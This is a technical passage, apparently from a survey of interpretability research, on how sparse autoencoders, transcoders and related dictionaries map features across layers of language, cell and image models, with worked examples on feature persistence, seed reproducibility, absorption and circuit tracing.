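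An older result concerns how many features are active, whatever they mean. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, broke the activations of four small BERT models into sparse sums of directions. Their main measure is

(squared error + λ × total activation) / (λ × largest activation).

If the reconstruction is exact, the measure equals the total activation divided by the largest activation. It is a rough count of active features that gives less weight to weak ones. For example, activations of 4, 4 and 2 give 10/4 = 2.5. On artificial data with a known answer, the measure was accurate up to about 20 features.

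The count was generally lowest at the embedding layer, rose with depth, and fell again in the last layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model detects more features from layer to layer, then keeps only those required to predict the next token. BERT predicts hidden words rather than next tokens, but the same reasoning could apply. The result fits with the middle layers being richer than the early or late ones, though a count cannot show that the additional features are concepts. The breaks between groups of layers in flow graphs and the peaks of crosscoder features at particular layers also cannot show that features are concepts.

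### Models of cells and images

If the pattern depends on language, models trained on other data may not share it. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a dictionary for every layer of Geneformer (18 layers) and scGPT (12 layers), transformers that process a cell's gene activity with a vector for each gene. Each dictionary had 4,608 features for Geneformer and 2,048 for scGPT, with 32 active at a time.

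A feature counted as annotated if its top 20 genes overlapped significantly with a known group in one of five biological databases, so no language model was needed to label it. In Geneformer, the annotated share fell from 58.6% at layer 0 to 45.4% at layer 8, recovered to about 56% at layers 10 and 11, and ended at 47.0%. Kendiukhov calls this curve U-shaped, although it falls again at the end. In scGPT, the share stayed between 28.7% and 33.9% with no clear trend. Only the early part of the Geneformer curve resembles the language results.

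Few features persisted across layers in Geneformer, the only one of the two models for which Kendiukhov reports match rates. At any layer, only 2% to 3% of features had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to that of a feature in the adjacent layer. Of the 4,608 features at layer 0, 114 had a match at layer 1, ten at layer 8, and none from layer 12 onwards.

The persistent features were also less likely to correspond to recognisable biology. Of the layer-0 features present in at most three layers, 59.6% were annotated, compared with only 3.7% of those present in four to ten layers, or about three of roughly 83 features. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the most persistent features had clear meanings.

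Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer rebuilds its biological content at every layer. The evidence is that 97.4% to 99.8% of features had at least one partner several layers later, meaning a feature that fired together with them more than eight times as often as chance would predict. But each feature had thousands of possible partners, which made finding at least one more likely. The same content could also have stayed in the network while its direction changed, as with features C and D in the earlier matching example.

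For images, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with 12,288 features on all 40 layers of DINOv2. They used the class token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image. For each feature, they took the image classes that activate it, found the smallest category in the WordNet hierarchy that contains them all, and calculated

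coverage = (classes that activate the feature) / (all classes in the category).

A layer-24 feature that fired on seven kinds of bird had a coverage of only 0.119. Most features at that layer fired on a single class or on many unrelated ones. By layer 36, there were 90 features that fired on several classes and had a coverage of 1, including those for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. Small categories are easier to cover completely, but the number of features with high coverage grew from layer to layer.

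This is good evidence that broader categories develop late in the class token, and it doesn't rely on generated labels. It isn't evidence for another form of "words first", because the class token held almost no usable information in the early layers. The model had not yet gathered that information from the rest of the image. A dictionary for the image patches could show a different order.

### Why persistence rates do not share a scale

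The published rates of persistence between adjacent layers range from 2% to over 95%:

| Study | Model | What counts as a match | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Activation correlation of at least 0.95 | Under half, falling to 20% in later layers |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 13% from layer 0 to 1, 84% from 1 to 2, then 60–70% |
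| Cho and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 17%, then 48%, then over 95% |
| Kendiukhov | Geneformer | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | 2–3% |

The different thresholds alone prevent a direct comparison of the studies' results. A feature whose closest counterpart has a cosine similarity of 0.5 counts as persisting under Cho and colleagues' test but as disappearing under Kendiukhov's. Even the same threshold is not equivalent across models. Random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.036 in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions and 0.021 in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304, so a chance match is less likely in Gemma. A larger dictionary makes a chance match more likely because it contains more candidates.

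The trend with depth can even reverse depending on whether features are compared by their directions or by when they fire. Both studies of GPT-2 small used dictionaries of the same size. The first transition is by far the least stable when features are compared by direction, but later transitions lose more features than early ones when features are compared by firing. The instability at the first transition may therefore come partly from a change in the directions that represent tokens, with many features, like the earlier one for "panic", still firing on the same words.

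*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that comparing activations can miss a feature. Applying one layer's dictionary to another layer fails if the feature's direction has turned or the feature has split. Training a separate dictionary for each layer fails if either dictionary did not learn the feature. The paper computes both similarities and keeps the higher one. This reduces missed matches, but taking the best of many candidates also makes accidental matches more likely. A useful baseline would be the match rate between two dictionaries trained separately on the *same* layer, since depth cannot explain any features lost there.

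## How far the map depends on the dictionary

Two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same network usually share only some of their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one, as SAE Match does, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

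The two runs shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the features without a good match had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other run responded to fragments of longer, often non-English words.

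### Features that recur and features that do not

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment with 96 random seeds, training TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because this test ignores the encoder. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

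Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and their descriptions were mostly about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor". Deleting a set of stable features reduced the variance explained by the reconstruction and worsened the language model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of dictionary on a GPT-2 with random weights, far fewer features were stable, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Stability therefore reflects something the network learned, but it doesn't show whether the network uses a stable feature.

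### The same subspace, divided differently

When a feature fails to recur, the second dictionary may have missed that part of the activations, or it may have covered the same part with different directions. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

No feature in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the runs share no features. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and each rebuilds the activation (1, 1, 1) exactly, with all of its features at an activation of 1.

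Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of one run's unstable features accurately approximated the space spanned by another run's unstable features. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run did almost as well on other runs. However, by a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively uses, the unstable features filled 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. Two random subspaces that large would already overlap a good deal, so the classifier is more convincing evidence than the approximation.

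Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features. Of the 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Features for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane much better than chance. Crowding features into a small subspace can therefore make them unstable, but the researchers do not claim that this explains all unstable features in real models.

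### How an animal feature can miss an elephant

Dictionaries can also differ in how general their features are. In feature splitting, a broad feature in one dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in another. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but stops firing in cases that a narrower feature covers.

Suppose a layer represents "animal" along (1, 0) and "elephant" along (0, 1). If we ignore anything specific to dogs, text about a dog gives (1, 0). Text about an elephant gives (1, 1), since an elephant is also an animal. The obvious dictionary has one feature for each direction. In an alternative dictionary, the animal feature has the encoder direction (1, −1), so it stays inactive on text about elephants, and the elephant feature has the decoder direction (0.71, 0.71), which includes the animal part.

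| Dictionary | Animal feature on "dog" | Animal feature on "elephant" | Elephant feature on "elephant" | Total activation on "elephant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Full absorption | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both vectors exactly. The second has a lower total activation and fewer active features, so sparse training favors it. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a pair of features like this, the sparsity loss keeps falling as absorption increases, as long as the narrower concept sometimes occurs. Absorption also appears in trained dictionaries, where one Gemma Scope feature at layer 3 fires on words starting with S but not on "short".

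Suppose layer 6 leaves these vectors unchanged, but the layer-5 dictionary has no absorption and the layer-6 dictionary has full absorption. On a prompt about elephants, the animal feature is active at layer 5 and inactive at layer 6, so layer 6 seems to have removed the concept. If the dictionaries were swapped, layer 6 would seem to have created it.

The matching methods described earlier would probably not reveal the problem. The two animal features have a decoder cosine of 1 and an encoder cosine of 0.71, while the two elephant features have a decoder cosine of 0.71 and an encoder cosine of 1, so both pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. If elephants make up 5% of the animal tokens, the animal features' Jaccard similarity is 0.95. The map would show the animal feature persisting in general but vanishing only on prompts about elephants.

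Splitting produces a more visible error. If an earlier layer's dictionary has one feature for animals in general, and the layer-6 dictionary instead has separate features for dogs, cats and elephants, one feature seems to disappear and three new ones seem to form. This might be what happened to the GPT-2 feature for "evidence", which was replaced by separate features for courts and other contexts. Training a second dictionary on layer 2 would help to check. If either layer-2 dictionary already had the court feature, its appearance in a later layer's dictionary would be weak evidence of a change in the network itself.

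### Width and the return of lost features

Researchers usually attribute feature splitting to dictionary width, because a larger dictionary has room for narrower features. If features kept splitting as the dictionary grew, a map made with 4,096 features per layer would have little in common with one made with 131,072.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this is too pessimistic. They assume that the activations really are sparse sums of "atomic" features and prove that, with suitable sparsity, a dictionary of limited size will recover the most common ones. If pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom i is active, a dictionary with m features recovers it whenever

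pᵢ ≥ C × (total of the shares of all atoms after the m most common),

where C is a constant. The total on the right shrinks as m grows, so a larger dictionary should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

One test of this dependence compared TopK dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas the principal components of the same collections shared at most 15%.

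These results show that small dictionaries are not arbitrary, but a small dictionary still lacks most of the features in a large one. The 70% of 4,096 features that persist equal about 2% of the 131,072 features in the large dictionary. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, so nobody yet knows whether the same rates hold for the residual stream.

More surprisingly, their theory predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. They tested this with features for the first letters of a text. The table shows how often the main feature for "a" fired on texts beginning with four two-letter combinations.

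| Features in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those cases instead, and each included some of the general "a" direction. The largest dictionary contained both the general and the specific features.

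But the largest dictionary also had more active features per text (128, versus 32 in the smallest). When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active features as well, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore result more from too strict a limit on active features than from the dictionary's width.

The effect of width on agreement between seeds is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs, quadrupling the width from 16,384 lowered the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

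### Sparsity and training data

Allowing more active features may reduce splitting, but it makes separate runs agree less. At layer 7 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 80. The variance explained rose from 86.2% to 90.2%, but the stable share fell from 61.9% to 49.9% and the unstable share rose from 5.3% to 11.8%. ReLU dictionaries with a sparsity penalty were the most reproducible. With about 62 active features, their stable share was 81%, but they explained only 83.3% of the variance. Reproducibility alone is not enough, since a list of directions fixed in advance would be perfectly reproducible but could still describe the network badly.

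The amount of training data also matters, far more for a dictionary's features than for its reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. In Gemma 2 2B, even 5 million activations gave a reconstruction only modestly worse than the reference's. The table shows how many features had encoder and decoder vectors that both matched the same reference feature, and how many of these also had both cosines above 0.7.

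| Training activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, cosines above 0.7 | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Having the same partner is weak evidence that two features are the same. One pair with moderately similar directions consisted of a feature for medical topics and a feature for mathematical expressions and code. Two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs also have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. Shared starting weights may explain many of the cases where the partners agree.

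The strict figures also need a baseline for comparison, because a second run on 500 million activations would not match the reference perfectly either. More data does not remove all disagreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

### Removing a feature and its match from another seed

Even when two runs contain matching features, those features may not be interchangeable in an experiment. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each setting, Li trained five dictionaries from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and paired every sampled feature with its match in each of the other four dictionaries, which gave 2,560 pairs.

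Li removed a feature from one layer, recorded the change in the model's final output, and then did the same with its match. If the changes on an image are Δ and Δ′, the error is

(sum of ‖Δ′ − Δ‖² over the images) / (sum of ‖Δ‖² over the images).

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A match with exactly the right effect but half the strength would barely pass.

| Model and layer | Features | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
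|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 11.9% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 51% | 40.5% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41.3% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used dictionaries with random decoder directions, so the passes were not due to chance. Almost all the passing pairs had both cosines above 0.7, but at layer 6, 208 of the 512 such pairs failed.

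The fairest comparison between layers is 11.9% with 40.5%, since those dictionaries have the same width, although Li developed the test on the setting that gave 40.5%. Depth may not explain the whole gap. The layer-6 dictionaries had about 552 active features per image patch, compared with 76 in the narrower layer-11 ones, and denser dictionaries tend to agree less in language models too. A change at layer 6 also passes through more layers before reaching the output.

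Li could usually predict the result without running the later layers, by comparing what the two features add at the layer itself. This error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the two lists of activations, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With r = 1 and both c and ρ equal to 0.9, the error is 0.38, so features that look very similar by either measure can still fail. Using the same cutoff of 0.25, this rule was wrong on only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three settings other than the development one.

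Instead of looking for a single match, Li fitted weighted sums of all the features in the second dictionary, but this raised the number of passes at layer 6 only from 304 to 345. Runs share subspaces, so a direction in one run may be a combination of another run's directions, but each of those features still switches on and off on different inputs.

### The same-layer control

The baseline suggested earlier is the match rate between two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different seeds. If the matching rule is the same one used between layers, this rate shows how much of the turnover between layers could come from retraining alone. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

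| Case | Features matched between layers 5 and 6 | Features matched between two dictionaries for layer 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| B | 40% | 95% | 42% |

Without the control, both cases appear to lose 60% of the features. In case A, retraining alone would lose 50%, so the change of layer accounts for only another 10 points. In case B, the change of layer accounts for 55 points. The ratio is a rough estimate of how many *reproducible* features persist. We can infer little from it about the others, which might have persisted without either dictionary capturing them.

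The control can also remove a trend. Suppose 30% of features have a match in the next layer early in a network and 45% do later. If the same-layer rates are 40% and 60%, the ratio is 75% in both places, and the later layers seem more stable only because their dictionaries are more reproducible. This is a realistic worry, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features in GPT-2 rose from 34% at layer 4 to 45% at layer 7 and 48% at layer 10.

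All the dictionaries should have the same width, sparsity and amount of training data, and each should start from a different seed. But Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, and they argue that the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues probably depend on this. Directions can stay close to their starting values during training, as they did in the Pythia dictionary described earlier, so two dictionaries with the same start could have similar directions for that reason alone. The matched features in Gemma 2 often had similar descriptions, however, so the matches may be real for Gemma Scope but harder to find between independently trained dictionaries. Counting how many matched pairs have the same index would be a quick check on the effect of the shared seed.

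Mapping studies seldom report the same-layer control. Cho and colleagues set their cosine threshold at 0.3 because that was three times the average for random pairs of features. This guards against chance matches but does not show how many features would be lost if the dictionary were retrained. Cao and colleagues ran three kinds of test, all of which match features between different layers.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 dictionaries for each layer of GPT-2 and used the same cosine threshold of 0.7 to match features across seeds and across neighbouring layers. Features that were stable across seeds were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. Many of the features that seem to vanish between layers would therefore also vanish if the dictionary were retrained on the same layer with a different seed.

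The sharp break that Cho and colleagues found after GPT-2's first layer may come partly from the dictionaries, since Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from different seeds agree less in early layers. The low overlap between the subspaces of the first two layers is stronger evidence of a real change, because subspaces seem to survive retraining better than single features.

### Useful without being unique

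Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a practical way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features a model truly uses. Someone who wants to steer a model needs one feature that works, and can test it directly. It doesn't matter to them if another seed would have produced a different feature that works equally well.

Researchers can also use differences between runs to build a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. Some features became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction.

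This defence does not cover every claim that people make from layer-by-layer maps. One good dictionary and an experiment are enough to show that a feature at layer 12 affects the answer. But a dictionary trained with another seed or width could overturn the claim that a concept first appears at layer 12, or that 60% of features disappear at the next layer. The defence also does not cover the hope, which Paulo and Belrose set out to test, of listing every feature in a model to check that it will never lie. A dictionary that misses a third of the interpretable features other runs find could easily miss one that matters for that check.

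## Dictionaries trained to predict later layers

Two features can have similar directions or fire on the same tokens even if neither helps produce the other. To find out whether one does, researchers have to follow the computation between them, and the MLP is the hardest part. A typical SAE feature before an MLP affects many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Researchers can measure how one feature affects another on a single prompt, but the result may not hold on other prompts.

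In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a feature on the other side of an MLP. Testing one prompt can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. To solve this, they replace the MLP with a dictionary trained to produce the same output.

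### How a transcoder replaces an MLP

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different target. An SAE on an MLP's output receives that output and rebuilds it. A transcoder receives the MLP's input x and predicts the output:

z = ReLU(E x + b)

ŷ = D z + c

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + …).

Once every MLP has a transcoder, only addition and attention separate a feature in one layer from a feature in a later one. Leaving out layer normalisation, the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j on the same token is then the same product that linked crosscoder features before and after an MLP:

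contribution = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ),

where dᵢ is the earlier feature's decoder direction and eⱼ is the later feature's encoder direction. The activation zᵢ depends on the prompt. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

Suppose feature B in layer 6 has the encoder direction (2, 1, −1) and an offset of −3. Feature A in layer 3 has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so its dot product with B's encoder is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Feature C in layer 4 has the decoder direction (0, 0, 1), so its dot product with B's encoder is −1, and nothing else contributes to B.

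| Prompt | Activation of A | Contribution of A | Activation of C | Contribution of C | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 | 1 × −1 = −1 | 6 − 1 − 3 = 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 | 4 × −1 = −4 | 6 − 4 − 3 = −1, so 0 |

A contributes 6 on both prompts, but B fires only on the first. Contributions also differ from the effects of ablation. Removing A on prompt 1 lowers B's activation by 2, not 6, because the activation can't go below zero.

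Features can also contribute to later tokens through attention. An attention head computes a weight for each earlier token, then adds a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those tokens to the later token's vector. Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention weights at their values for the prompt, which makes these contributions simple products as well. Their method therefore shows what a head moved from an earlier token, but not why the head attended to that token.

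The same arithmetic links features to the model's input by comparing encoder directions with token embeddings, as described earlier. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Eastern European surnames.

#### Identifying a feature without seeing the text

Dunefsky and colleagues tested these contributions by trying to work out what features respond to without looking at any text that activates them. They could use weights, activations and token positions, but not the tokens themselves.

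One such feature was feature 355 in GPT-2 small's layer-8 transcoder. On a prompt that strongly activated it, the largest contributions from the current token came from layer-0 features whose top tokens were semicolons. Other contributions came through attention from earlier tokens. These included a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967 from one token back, a feature for surnames from two tokens back, and an opening bracket from further back. The team guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in citations. They then looked at the text, and the top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

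This is better evidence than an explanation written after reading the examples, since the guess could have been wrong. But each study covers only one feature, and the paper presents only a few.

A second case study uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 37. Earlier work had traced much of this ability to the MLP in layer 10. In the transcoder for that MLP, the most important features fire on start years in a certain range and promote the years after it. When the experimenters kept only a few transcoder features, these preserved more of the ability than the same number of MLP neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, possibly because it promoted all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

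#### Comparison with SAEs

To test whether transcoder features are harder to understand than SAE features, Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 random transcoder features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M with 50 SAE features and labelled them without knowing which were which. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features to be interpretable. Among these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to fire on one token regardless of context. At equal sparsity, inserting a transcoder into GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M or Pythia-1.4B raised the loss no more than inserting an SAE, and often less. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders.

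Later comparisons favor transcoders more clearly. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders get higher automated interpretability scores than SAEs at the same reconstruction loss. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP outputs are, by design, sparse sums of vectors from a fixed list. An SAE could in principle learn that list exactly, and its task is easier because its input is the same output it must reconstruct. The transcoder still did better on every metric in every configuration.

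#### Features that copy neurons

The contribution formula exactly describes the transcoder, but the transcoder may not compute its output the way the MLP does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) checked this in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. These "neuron features" are a minority of each dictionary, but they account for 58% to 83% of all feature activations in the late layers of Gemma 3 models.

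They then compared the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, which are matrices describing how a small change in each input changes each output. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. It was the same when they used only the transcoder's neuron features, and about 0.05 when they used only its other features. The other features also varied more between training runs. Two transcoders trained with different seeds, each with about 32,000 features, shared 9,800 features, of which 7,600 were neuron features.

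This weakens the case for reading contributions between the remaining features as steps in the model's own computation. Transcoders are still useful because they have features for two-word phrases that no single neuron represents. For 76% of 1,500 such phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. The Jacobian test also covers only small changes to the input, not the removal of whole features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes one proposed remedy, which is to penalize differences between the Jacobians during training.

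### Circuits as linear graphs

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, combined transcoders for GPT-2 small's MLPs with SAEs for its embeddings and attention outputs. With attention weights held fixed, the activation of any feature u is

aᵤ = ReLU(sum over earlier features v of kᵥᵤ × aᵥ),

where kᵥᵤ is the weight of the link from v to u. They also broke down the attention weights, which Dunefsky and colleagues had left unexplained. Before the final normalisation, a head's score for a pair of tokens is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, so one can see which pair made the head attend.

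The circuit-finding algorithm works backwards from an output or a chosen feature. At each step, it calculates how much each earlier feature contributes and drops the small contributors before moving further back. The standard method drops them at the end, so an early feature can get credit for influence that passes through features missing from the final circuit. On 20 prompts, the new method preserved more of the output with the same number of features. Because the graph is linear, the contributions of its starting points add up exactly to the output, so a circuit can be scored without ablation.

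In one circuit, a layer-1 feature fires on tokens inside square brackets. A layer-0 feature for the opening bracket activates it, and a feature for the closing bracket suppresses it, mostly through a single attention head. Just after a nested pair of brackets closed, the opening-bracket feature contributed 314% of the activation, and negative contributions cancelled the excess.

The method also separated two computations that earlier work had treated as one. GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and also when the sentence starts with "When Mary and John". The same attention heads matter in both versions, but Ge and colleagues found entirely different features. When "Mary" comes after "and", a feature for names in that position helps the model retrieve it. When "Mary" comes first, the model uses a feature that GPT-4 described as marking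 the likely main topic. These circuits come from individual prompts and leave out the SAEs' reconstruction errors, so they may not generalize.

### Transcoders in an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1 schnell, which turns noise into an image by running the same network four times. Its early layers keep separate vectors for the prompt and the image, which interact through attention. The team trained a transcoder for each of these two streams at each layer studied, and gave it the step number as an extra input. In all six comparisons, the transcoders had about the same error as SAEs of equal sparsity, or slightly less.

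They traced 20 image features back to their sources. The text stream supplied 89.9% of the total contribution, ignoring signs, at the first step and 5.4% at the last. In an intervention that supports this result, suppressing text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether contributions are a better guide to which features to change than firing together is. FLUX often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. To correct such errors, they suppressed an image feature for red and three text features, varying how they chose the three text features. The table shows results for eight prompts, with 30 images per prompt.

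| Choice of text features | Requested color | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No features suppressed | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red image feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the contribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in color between the last two rows is not statistically significant, so the graph's main benefit was damaging fewer objects. The team had already used the graph's three features successfully on three of the eight prompts.

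The graphs leave a lot unexplained. Apart from constant terms, earlier features accounted for only 46% of the target's value for image features, and error terms accounted for another 30%. For text features, earlier features accounted for 84%.

### End-to-end SAEs

Transcoders and ordinary SAEs are both trained to minimise squared error, which does not measure how later layers use a vector. Suppose a layer's vector is (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. Reconstructing it as (10, 0) gives a squared error of only 1 but loses the number that later layers use, while reconstructing it as (0, 1) gives an error of 100 but leaves the model's output unchanged.

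Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore trained SAEs to preserve the model's output. They inserted the SAE's reconstruction at one layer, as in the usual scoring test, but then updated the SAE's weights based on the result, keeping the model's weights fixed. The loss is a sparsity penalty plus the KL divergence between the new and original next-token probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The loss does not require the SAE to reconstruct the vector at its own layer.

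The danger is that such an SAE may produce the right output by a different route. A second version therefore adds the squared error at every *later* layer:

loss = output KL + sparsity penalty + β × (average squared error at later layers).

The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that preserve the model's performance about equally well.

| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in the model's loss |
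|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Many of the features in an ordinary SAE therefore contribute little to the model's predictions. At equal sparsity, both new versions raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. The new versions' features were at least as easy for a language model to describe, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

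The version trained on output alone had much higher errors at later layers than the ordinary SAE, and two runs with different seeds learned quite different features. Evidently, many sets of features can give the same output. Adding the later layers to the loss reduced those errors to about the ordinary SAE's level in the last layers and made the features similar across seeds. The combined version is therefore the better choice for mapping a model. But Braun and colleagues still trained each SAE separately, so its features have no explicit links to those of the next layer's SAE.

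### Sparse-to-sparse learning

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) builds these links into training. Its method, S2S, trains the active features at each layer to predict those at the next.

Each layer t has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the residual stream vector hₜ entering the layer and keeps the K largest values as the sparse list zₜ. The decoder uses that list to predict the vector after the layer:

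zₜ = TopK(Eₜ hₜ + bₜ)

ĥₜ₊₁ = Dₜ zₜ + cₜ.

Unlike a standard transcoder, this kind of dictionary covers the attention block as well as the MLP, and it predicts the whole running vector rather than the layer's addition to it. The encoder reads only one token's vector, so it can predict what attention will add from other tokens only as far as that vector allows.

#### The two training phases

In phase 1, K is 64, and each layer learns to predict the next layer's full vector by minimising ‖ĥₜ₊₁ − hₜ₊₁‖². The final layer instead learns to match the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence. This phase gives every dictionary a reasonable starting point.

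In phase 2, K falls to 32 and training runs backwards. The final layer trains again on the output probabilities and is then frozen. The layer before it learns to predict the final layer's active features, is frozen in turn, and becomes the target for the layer before that, continuing back to the first layer. At each step, the next layer's frozen encoder converts the predicted vector into a sparse list ẑₜ₊₁, and the loss compares this with the list from the real vector:

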